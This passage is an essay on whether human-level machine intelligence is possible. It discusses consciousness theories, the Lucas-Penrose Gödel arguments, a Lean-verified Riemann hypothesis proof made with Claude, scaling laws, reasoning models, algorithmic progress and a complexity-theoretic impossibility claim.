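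Calculations using integrated information theory also support separating intelligence from consciousness. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues compared a small network of on-off units with a simple computer programmed to simulate it. The computer went through the same sequence of states as the network, so the two were functionally equivalent. Yet by the theory's measure, the network formed an integrated whole, while the computer broke up into small parts with little integration. Reprogramming the computer to simulate a different network did not change this result. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer might reproduce everything a person does, possibly even by simulating the person's neurons, without having the person's experience.

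Many researchers reject integrated information theory, and in 2023 more than a hundred of them signed a letter calling it pseudoscience. If the theory is true, though, ordinary computers could do human-level work without being conscious. Uploading a person's mind to such a computer would not preserve their consciousness, but HLMI would still be possible.

### What consciousness does for people

These cases show at most that behaviour could in principle occur without experience. Consciousness might still be so useful that nobody could build a generally intelligent system without it. Some evidence for this comes from people with damage to the visual cortex who say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet can point to objects there far more accurately than chance. They seldom use this ability unless asked to guess. A thirsty person who could see a glass of water only in this way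 might well leave it on the table.

Global workspace theory offers an explanation of why intelligence might require consciousness. If a driver is chatting to a passenger when a child runs into the road, the sight of the child immediately becomes available to every mental process that might need it, so the driver can brake, shout a warning and later describe what happened. Specialised processes that did not share information would be much worse at dealing with new situations, in which nobody has worked out in advance what information each process needs.

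In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022), Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues examined three theories of consciousness. One is global workspace theory. Another connects consciousness with generating information about things that are not present, and the third connects it with the brain's simplified model of its own attention. All three associate conscious processes with some aspect of general intelligence. Juliani and colleagues suggest that AI research aim for mental time travel, the ability to relive past events and imagine future ones, which they think draws on the processes described by all three theories.

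That makes the first premise more plausible but does not help the argument as a whole. Juliani and colleagues also found that AI researchers had already begun to build parts of these mechanisms into neural networks. A workspace is a way of sharing information, which engineers can build in software. Human-level machines are possible whether or not a working workspace is all there is to consciousness. If it is, the machine will be conscious, and if it isn't, the machine will have the useful part without consciousness.

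Block later distinguished two senses of "conscious". Information is access-conscious if a person can use it in reasoning, speech and action. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it feels like to be in it. The workspace explains why access consciousness might be necessary for general intelligence, but the mystery about consciousness is mostly about the phenomenal kind.

Consciousness would rule out human-level machine intelligence only if it contributed something to intelligence that no machine could provide by other means. Roger Penrose has made the most detailed case that it does.

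### The Gödel argument

Penrose's case relies on a theorem about formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, stated so exactly that a computer can check every step. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system S that includes a moderate amount of arithmetic must leave some arithmetical truth unproved. For each such system he showed how to construct a sentence G, now called its Gödel sentence, which in effect states:

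"S cannot prove this sentence."

G states that S never proves G. If S proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which would contradict G. So if S is consistent, it never proves G, and G is true.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas used the theorem in 1961 to argue that the mind is not a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out his reasoning, which is roughly this:

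1. Any machine that produces truths of arithmetic works by fixed rules, so it corresponds to some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, the machine cannot prove the Gödel sentence of S.
3. A human mathematician can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine cannot, and her mind is not that machine.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms. But this would create a new machine with its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas could apply the same argument to that machine, and so on forever.

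The standard reply is that the theorem shows only that G is true *if S is consistent*, which a machine can also prove. The mathematician gets further than the machine only if she knows that S is consistent. She may well be confident of this if S has only a few simple axioms about whole numbers, but a computer that used stronger axioms could prove those consistent, so this does not distinguish her from machines in general. To show that she is not a machine at all, she would need to know that whatever system described her own reasoning was consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if she is a consistent formal system of this kind, she cannot prove her own consistency.

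Lucas replied that people must be consistent, or at least not inconsistent in the relevant way. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could prove that 2 + 2 = 5. People do not believe just anything, and they try to remove contradictions they notice. He called human inconsistencies "mistakes rather than set policies".

A contradiction can stay hidden for a long time without doing harm. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found one in the axioms on which the logician Gottlob Frege had spent years building arithmetic. The computer scientist Drew McDermott points to the four-colour theorem, which says four colours are enough for any flat map. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the error. Penrose answers that such mistakes can be corrected and only what mathematicians regard as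 "unassailably" true counts. McDermott objects that Penrose never makes clear what that means. Frege's case suggests that even a careful logician can be wrong about his axioms.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a different difficulty. Writing down a system's Gödel sentence requires knowing exactly what the system is. If a person's mathematical ability corresponds to a formal system, that system could be about as complicated as her brain, and she might never be able to write down its Gödel sentence, let alone see that it was true. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help her. *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) explains why outside help makes no difference. A system can, without contradiction, use outside information to establish something it could not prove alone. A machine could also learn that it was consistent if someone reliable told it.

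Lucas's conclusion would be modest even if it followed from his premises. He said he was trying to show only that minds are better than machines in one respect, not in general. A machine whose only weakness was that it could not recognise its own Gödel sentence could still practise law, treat patients and prove nearly every theorem anyone cares about.

### Penrose's version

Penrose thinks that mathematicians rely on conscious understanding, that no computation can reproduce it, and that this applies to understanding in general. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he concludes that mathematicians do not find truths by a method that they could know to be sound, meaning one that never leads to a false statement. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) treats this as support for the view that computers cannot understand anything. Chalmers accepts Penrose's cautious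 conclusion about mathematicians but thinks it does not rule out that people are machines, because they could be sound machines and be unable to tell that they were sound.

Penrose also offers an argument that avoids Benacerraf's difficulty, because it doesn't require anyone to inspect a system and see that it is sound. In Chalmers's simplified version, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that I know my reasoning is captured by a formal system F.
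2. I know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound. The system F′, which is F plus the true statement "I am F", must then be sound too.
3. So I know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot establish this.
5. But I am F and I know it, so my reasoning is now the same as that of F′. I both can and cannot establish the sentence, which is a contradiction.
6. So I do not know that my reasoning is captured by F, and the same goes for any other formal system.

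Chalmers considers this argument much better than Lucas's, but thinks the contradiction comes from a different assumption, "I know that I am sound", which is contradictory without any mention of machines. This can be shown with a sentence H that reads "I do not believe H".

1. If I believed H, I would also know that I believed it, and so I would have contradictory beliefs.
2. I am certain that I have no contradictory beliefs. So I conclude that I do not believe H.
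3. But that is exactly what H states, so now I do believe H.
4. I therefore have contradictory beliefs after all.

The same reasoning would lead to a contradiction even for an angel or an immaterial soul, provided it could do arithmetic, reflect on its own beliefs and feel certain of its own consistency. Avoiding the contradiction requires giving up that certainty, rather than the idea that we are machines. People may be sound, as long as they cannot be completely certain that they are.

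According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), most philosophers and logicians find the anti-mechanist arguments of Lucas and Penrose unconvincing, but they disagree about what is wrong with them. In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (2020), Krajewski holds that Gödel's theorems alone do not imply that the mind is more than a machine, and notes that Gödel thought so too. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that it can never solve. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion, that either the brain involves non-computable processes or there is a true arithmetical statement that an idealised human could not prove.

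Gödel seems to have favoured the view that the mind surpasses any machine, but the alternative, that some mathematical problems are beyond human ability, would not be surprising. Many problems have gone unsolved for centuries, and nothing guarantees that mathematicians could solve every one, even with unlimited time.

Penrose also suggests that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and that explaining it will require new physical laws. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections. One is that the brain may be too warm, and its proteins too floppy, for delicate quantum effects to matter. Another is that Penrose never identifies a change in the connections between neurons that only quantum processes could produce. Chalmers adds that quantum processes seem no better than computation at explaining why we have subjective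 experience at all.

Penrose's argument depends on the new physics because ordinary unpredictability would not stop a computer from reaching human-level intelligence. In *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, Penrose (2012) accepts that a computer can simulate a chaotic system realistically even when it cannot predict what that particular system will do, and a human-level machine needs only the simulation. If thought does depend on undiscovered, non-computable physics, digital computers will fall short, and engineers will need the kind of quantum device that Chalmers had in mind.

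### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

If mathematical insight depended on something no computer has, we would expect computers to struggle with problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. The Riemann hypothesis was perhaps the most famous of these. It states that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, and it implies a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the standard formula predicts about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error there can be no more than about 550, and a similar limit holds however far one counts.

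On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found while working with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. Lean's kernel, a small central program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, so nobody has to read the code to know that the proof is valid.

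People do have to check that the code proves the right statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did this. Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. The communities declared "full confidence" in it one day after its release.

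Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a group at Anthropic soon used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length, and that this version also passed the checks.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a note in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and he found how to carry them over to the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". An older proof of a related result depends on counting some zeros several times, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating this with a long chain of operations called theta lifts and worked out how long the chain should be.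 The note's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result amazing but thinks that current AI could not have achieved it alone. He credits Alpöge with guiding the whole process and points out that it depended on Lean and on Mathlib, which people had spent years building. This is a fair objection to treating the proof as evidence that HLMI has arrived, since HLMI requires unaided machines. It is weaker as a defence of Penrose, because human mathematicians also build on earlier results and few of them work without colleagues.

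The human share of the work may also vary between results. Claude (2026), an August 2026 paper on the zeta function, lists the model as its author and credits it with both the argument and its verification. One person posed the problem and guided the investigation, and two others, including Alpöge, studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it.

Alpöge credits Claude with the chain of theta lifts, which amazed him. A defender of Penrose could say that Alpöge supplied the conscious understanding and Claude did the calculation, but that fits only the opening idea, not the theta lifts. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admits he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. A version in ordinary prose that he wrote with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026)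 wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he expected mathematicians to take some time to digest the proof.

So no human being understood those parts when Claude produced them. This means that a computer can either understand advanced mathematics, in whatever sense Penrose has in mind, or do it without understanding it. Either way, the proof is strong evidence that computers can do research-level mathematics, but it is not evidence about whether Claude experiences anything.

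The logic of the Gödel argument is unaffected, because Gödel's theorem never ruled out such a proof. The theorem implies that for any consistent system there is some truth it cannot prove. The Riemann hypothesis turned out not to be one of these truths for Lean, since it follows from Lean's axioms. A program that simply tried every possible text in order of length would have found a proof eventually. It would have needed an absurdly long time. If the short version has 30 characters on each line and there are 50 possible characters, the number of texts of that length is

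50^(30 × 76,000) ≈ 10^3,900,000.

Claude and Alpöge found their proof in weeks, which requires a good sense of where to look. Mathematical insight seems to be largely that ability, and Gödel's theorem doesn't limit how good a computer can become at it.

Checking the proof also shows that mathematicians are in a position Lucas thought only machines were in. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they never accept a false proof. But as the Lean and Mathlib communities say, that guarantee depends on set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Mathematicians trust set theory because it seems right and nobody has found a contradiction in it. They cannot prove its consistency without other assumptions, which they would have to trust on the same grounds.

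Marcus compares the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. The comparison understates Claude's range, since Claude also writes software and answers questions about law and medicine. But he is right that Lean gave Claude an advantage it would not have in most work. Lean can reject a faulty proof within hours, while a shopkeeper may wait months to learn that she ordered the wrong stock, and even then she may not know why it failed to sell.

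## Whether scaling is enough

Scaling means improving a model with more computation, data and parameters, but without a new method. It may be enough for work with slow and unclear feedback, such as running a shop, or that work may need methods that nobody has invented yet. People who argue about whether scaling is enough often mix up three claims: that scaling alone will lead to human-level machine intelligence, that scaling combined with new ideas will, and that no feasible amount of either will. Only the third claim conflicts with conditional inevitability.

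### What a scaling law predicts

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how engineers score the predictions. For example, they give the model "I really like" and look up the probability it assigns to the actual next token, "chocolate". They do this for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results to get the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

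A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of text. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who trained over 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted a curve to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 1.69 is irreducible because text is partly unpredictable. For example, "I really like" could continue with "tennis" or many other words. The other two terms shrink as the model grows and is trained on more text.

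Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 (the parameter term) + 0.163 (the data term), or about 1.94. With ten times as much computation, they would increase parameters and tokens each by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The parameter term would then fall to 0.056 and the data term to 0.118, reducing the predicted loss to 1.86.

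| Computation, relative to Chinchilla | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 10 | 1.86 | 15.5% |
| 100 | 1.81 | 16.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.78 | 16.9% |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 18.5% |

Each tenfold increase in training compute produces about 70% as much improvement as the one before. The exact numbers are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues re-analysed the data in 2024, found mistakes in the original fit, and put the part of the prediction error that scaling can't remove at about 1.82. But the general pattern, that steady gains require more and more compute, has held across many models.

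The scaling formula predicts a model's loss, but not which abilities it will have. Suppose a calculation takes 20 steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes correctly in about 1% of cases. At 95% per step it succeeds in 36% of cases, and at 99% in 82%. A model whose predictions improve gradually can therefore seem to acquire an ability suddenly. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. So nobody can use the formula to work out how much computation a model would need to run a shop well, or whether any amount would be enough.

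### Text, electricity and money

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of public text suitable for training, and expected companies to have used all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. A common rule based on Chinchilla is to use 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training it would take

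6 × (1.5 × 10¹³) × (3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations.

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The supply of text would therefore allow training runs at least 270 times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of about 1.74 for the largest run the text would allow, which would remove four-fifths of the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the irreducible loss of 1.69.

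Companies can also stretch the supply of training text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times is almost as useful as training on new text. Models can also write training material, which works best in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a computer can throw out the wrong answers.

Electricity is a more immediate problem. At 5 × 10¹¹ useful operations per joule, roughly the efficiency of the leading chips of 2025, a run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days would need about 23 megawatts. A run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations over the same period would need about 6.3 gigawatts, the output of six large nuclear reactors. More efficient chips or a longer run would reduce the power needed.

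Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecast that the leading models of 2030 would require gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars, and judged both achievable. But spending cannot keep growing tenfold for much longer. Two tenfold increases from $300 billion would bring it to $30 trillion, about a quarter of what the world produces in a year. Once spending slows, growth in computing power would depend mainly on better chips. Scaling alone will therefore be enough only if human-level intelligence requires just a few more tenfold increases in computing power.

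### Doubts about scaling alone

Most AI researchers who answered one large survey doubted that scaling would be enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report it published in March 2025. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The phrase is vague, so it is unclear whether respondents counted the reasoning models that had just appeared as a current approach. The survey is also old by the standards of the field. It measured doubts about scaling, so a respondent who was certain that AGI would come by some other route should also have answered "very unlikely".

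AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* collected many older reasons for doubt, published up to 2019. Critics argued that neural networks needed too much data, did not form causal models of the world, could not recombine familiar ideas in new ways and lacked common sense. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed to tasks that researchers had worked on for decades without success, including open-ended question answering and skilful handling of objects by a robot arm, and thought that human-level AI would take hundreds of years. Chatbots now routinely answer open-ended questions, so at least one of these supposed barriers has been overcome. The complaint about data still seems right. A person hears perhaps 100 million words before adulthood, while Chinchilla was trained on more than ten thousand times as many tokens.

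François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks, defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and thinks that larger models mostly store more skills. He argued in 2025 that companies had scaled up pretraining about 50,000-fold while scores on his first benchmark rose only from 0% to around 10%. OpenAI's o3 model then scored 76% by reasoning at length about each puzzle. Chollet took this as support for his view, because he thought the improvement came from adapting to each problem rather than from a larger pretrained network. He was probably right about the cause, but the industry found the missing method within about five years of his first benchmark, and machines have since nearly mastered the much harder ARC-AGI-3.

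Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has called language models a dead end on the road to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is about errors. If each token has an independent chance e of sending the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error, the chance of an error-free answer is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. LeCun's argument is weak because it assumes that an error can never be undone. A model that reasons before it answers can notice a mistake and go back. No system that left such errors uncorrected could have written a valid proof tens of thousands of lines long.

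LeCun also compares how much data language models and children learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as all the text used to train a large model. LeCun concludes that machines need to learn how the world works from something like video. But people who are blind from birth become intelligent without that visual data, so the comparison can't show that intelligence requires it. The comparison is more persuasive for physical work, such as wiring houses, which people learn largely by watching and doing.

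Ilya Sutskever's doubts are more surprising because he co-founded OpenAI and was an early champion of scaling. In December 2024 he said that pretraining as the field knew it would end, since there is only one internet. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research. His main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people. A student who practises one kind of problem for 10,000 hours may get better at it than a student who practises for 100, but the student who practised less will often be better at everything else.

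Recent results count against the idea that pretraining was finished. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This does not refute Sutskever's complaint about generalisation, and research may have caused the faster fall.

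*What General Intelligence Requires* makes a more abstract objection. It lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from computing, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that no continuation of scaling could satisfy them all because they belong to different levels of description. For example, taking part in a legal system can't be defined in terms of network parameters. But changes at one level can still produce changes at another. Money can't be defined in terms of physics, because coins, paper and electronic records can all serve as money, yet a printing press makes banknotes by physical means. Larger networks might acquire legal competence in a similar way, and only tests can show whether they do.

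Chollet, LeCun and Sutskever, who are critics of scaling alone, have all founded companies to look for better methods. They are betting their careers on combining new ideas with scaling or with something cheaper.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

Companies made two large changes of method in the mid-2020s. One was to use much more reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program checks each attempt and gives it a reward r, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then adjusts the parameters to make each attempt more or less probable, in proportion to

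r − r̄,

where r̄ is the average reward. If two attempts out of eight succeed, r̄ is 0.25. Each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25, so the model shifts towards whatever the successful attempts had in common. Pretraining teaches it to imitate what people have written. Reinforcement learning can teach it ways of solving problems that nobody has written down.

The other change was to let models reason at answer time. Instead of replying at once, a reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, tries alternatives and checks them, which may take thousands of times as much computation as a quick reply. It can also make many separate attempts. If each has a chance p of success and a reliable checker can pick out a correct one, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

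1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt at a problem has a 5% chance of success, fifty attempts give a 92% chance of solving it. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that a success can be recognised. Both assumptions hold better for a computer-checked proof than for a shop's order of winter coats.

Companies also scale reinforcement learning and reasoning, which supporters of scaling may cite as evidence for their view, but researchers had to make these methods work first. If every method counts as scaling once a company spends a lot of money on it, "scaling is enough" means little more than "AI research will succeed". On a stricter definition that excludes new methods, no leading company has relied on scaling alone since about 2024.

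### Where the recent gains came from

OpenAI and Anthropic have published pretraining losses that help to separate these methods. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released OpenAI's figures in November 2026, and Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, replied with Anthropic's on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, something other than pretraining must account for most of the difference.

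机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) is a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's post and gives many of the figures. The ability scores come from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
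| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The two companies measure loss on different data, so only losses from the same company are comparable. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5, a larger model with a clearly better loss, scored 12 points below o3. This is about the closest anyone has come to a direct comparison of more pretraining with a new method, and the new method produced the larger gain.

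Mowshowitz points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the company's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived.

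*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka similarly thinks that pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply it. The figures fit this view too, since reinforcement learning on a very poor predictor would have few successes to learn from. Pretraining seems to be necessary, but this doesn't show that it is sufficient.

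The recent fall in OpenAI's loss may not be due to scaling. The published graph plots the loss by date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training computation. Without that graph, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better data or network designs. There is also some doubt about the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

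Anthropic's Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of getting results from a given amount of computation. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the limit of 10²⁶ operations for most of the year's models includes reinforcement learning. A reply points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the limit applies only to "most" models. Still, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the forefront without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

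Estimating algorithmic progress requires a common scale for models that took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, built one by giving each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and assuming that the model's score is about

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model scores 50% on a test when its ability equals the test's difficulty. Because some models have been tested on several of the tests, the researchers can fit all the abilities and difficulties together. From this fit, they estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. If that held for three years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 6³, or 216, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would do what once took about 2 × 10²⁸.

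Other estimates vary widely. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that methods for matching an earlier model become 16 to 60 times more efficient each year. A critic replied that this result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers probably used a great deal of computation to compensate for inefficient methods, which makes any later model look like a huge advance. The sixfold figure is more plausible, but even a much lower one would mean that better methods account for a large share of progress.

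### Ideas that depend on scale

New ideas and scaling are partly linked, because some ideas only help in large models. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the Transformer, a network design that compares each word directly with all the earlier ones. It replaced a design called the LSTM, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* calls the change hugely important and says the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The Transformer might have seemed not worth the effort on the computers of 1997, when the LSTM was new.

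Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how this can distort estimates of progress. Suppose a company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations. In 2026 it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it. The new methods then seem about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, it might find that the old methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, which makes the new methods only 2.5 times as efficient at that scale. The rest of the apparent gain exists only because computation grew.

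Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, so that computation has little time to grow between measurements and the distortion is small. Companies have not published the data that would show whether this is true. If Davidson is right, ideas would keep most of their value even if training runs stopped getting larger.

Research itself also uses computation, since the only way to find out whether an idea works is usually to train a model with it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

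(research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45.

If AI systems increased the labour tenfold while the computation for experiments stayed fixed, progress would be 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. If both grew tenfold, progress would be ten times as fast. The exponents are guesses, but the model shows why Kaplan can hold both that algorithms have driven most of the progress and that computation may be the most important resource for AI research. A company can train its final AI model with fairly little computation after using far more on failed experiments.

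A shortage of power or money would slow new ideas as well as larger models, but it would not stop them. The evidence of the past three years supports the claim that scaling and new ideas together produce large gains. Those gains may still not be enough for machines to do every kind of human work, and some researchers think they have proved that scaling and new ideas cannot be enough.

### The intractability proof

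In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues try to prove that nobody can create human-like or human-level intelligence by learning from data, because the task is intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size n. For n = 300, a method that takes n³ steps needs 27 million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If learning to be human-like is intractable, no realistic amount of computation will be enough, even with a better learning method.

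They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under highly idealised conditions. She can draw examples from a distribution 𝒟, each consisting of a situation s and something a person did in it. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A no longer than some limit K that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance:

P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation s, and vertical bars give the number of members in a set. Suppose there are 30 possible replies to a remark and a person might give any of 3. Random choice succeeds 10% of the time, so the program has to beat 10% by a small margin ε(n). The engineer's learning method may also fail sometimes, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible. The claim is that nobody can meet even this very low standard.

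The proof connects this task with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone can draw examples from a distribution of strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label that is also 0 or 1. She knows that either some short program predicts the label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. She has to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard. The argument then goes as follows:

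1. Suppose that a fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to M, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. If a perfect short program exists, M has a reasonable chance of finding a program that beats chance.
4. If none exists, whatever M finds will do no better than chance.
5. Testing M's program on new examples, and repeating the process a few times, therefore reveals which case it is.
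6. So M would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, and no such method M exists.

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in the second step. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce 𝒟 as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the formal proof 𝒟 can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on arbitrary strings of 0s and 1s, so it could fail at step 3, and the contradiction would disappear. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

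Guerzhoy illustrates the error by replacing human intelligence with other tasks. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would also show that no machine can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Similarly, a general class of puzzles can be intractable even though many puzzles in it are easy.

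Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players mostly make legal moves, and English speakers seldom produce random strings of letters. Network designs also have inductive biases, which make some patterns easier to learn than others. The designs that first did well on ImageNet applied the same local feature detectors across the whole picture, which suits photographs. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that no learning method has biases that suit it.

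A defender might reply that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes every pattern a computer can produce, including unlearnable ones. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people can hold only a few things in mind at once and use pen and paper for anything complicated. Learning gets easier if the training data includes what they write down, and without it the task may be impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, no machine could learn to predict messages that a spy encrypts with a secret random key, but neither could a person without the key.

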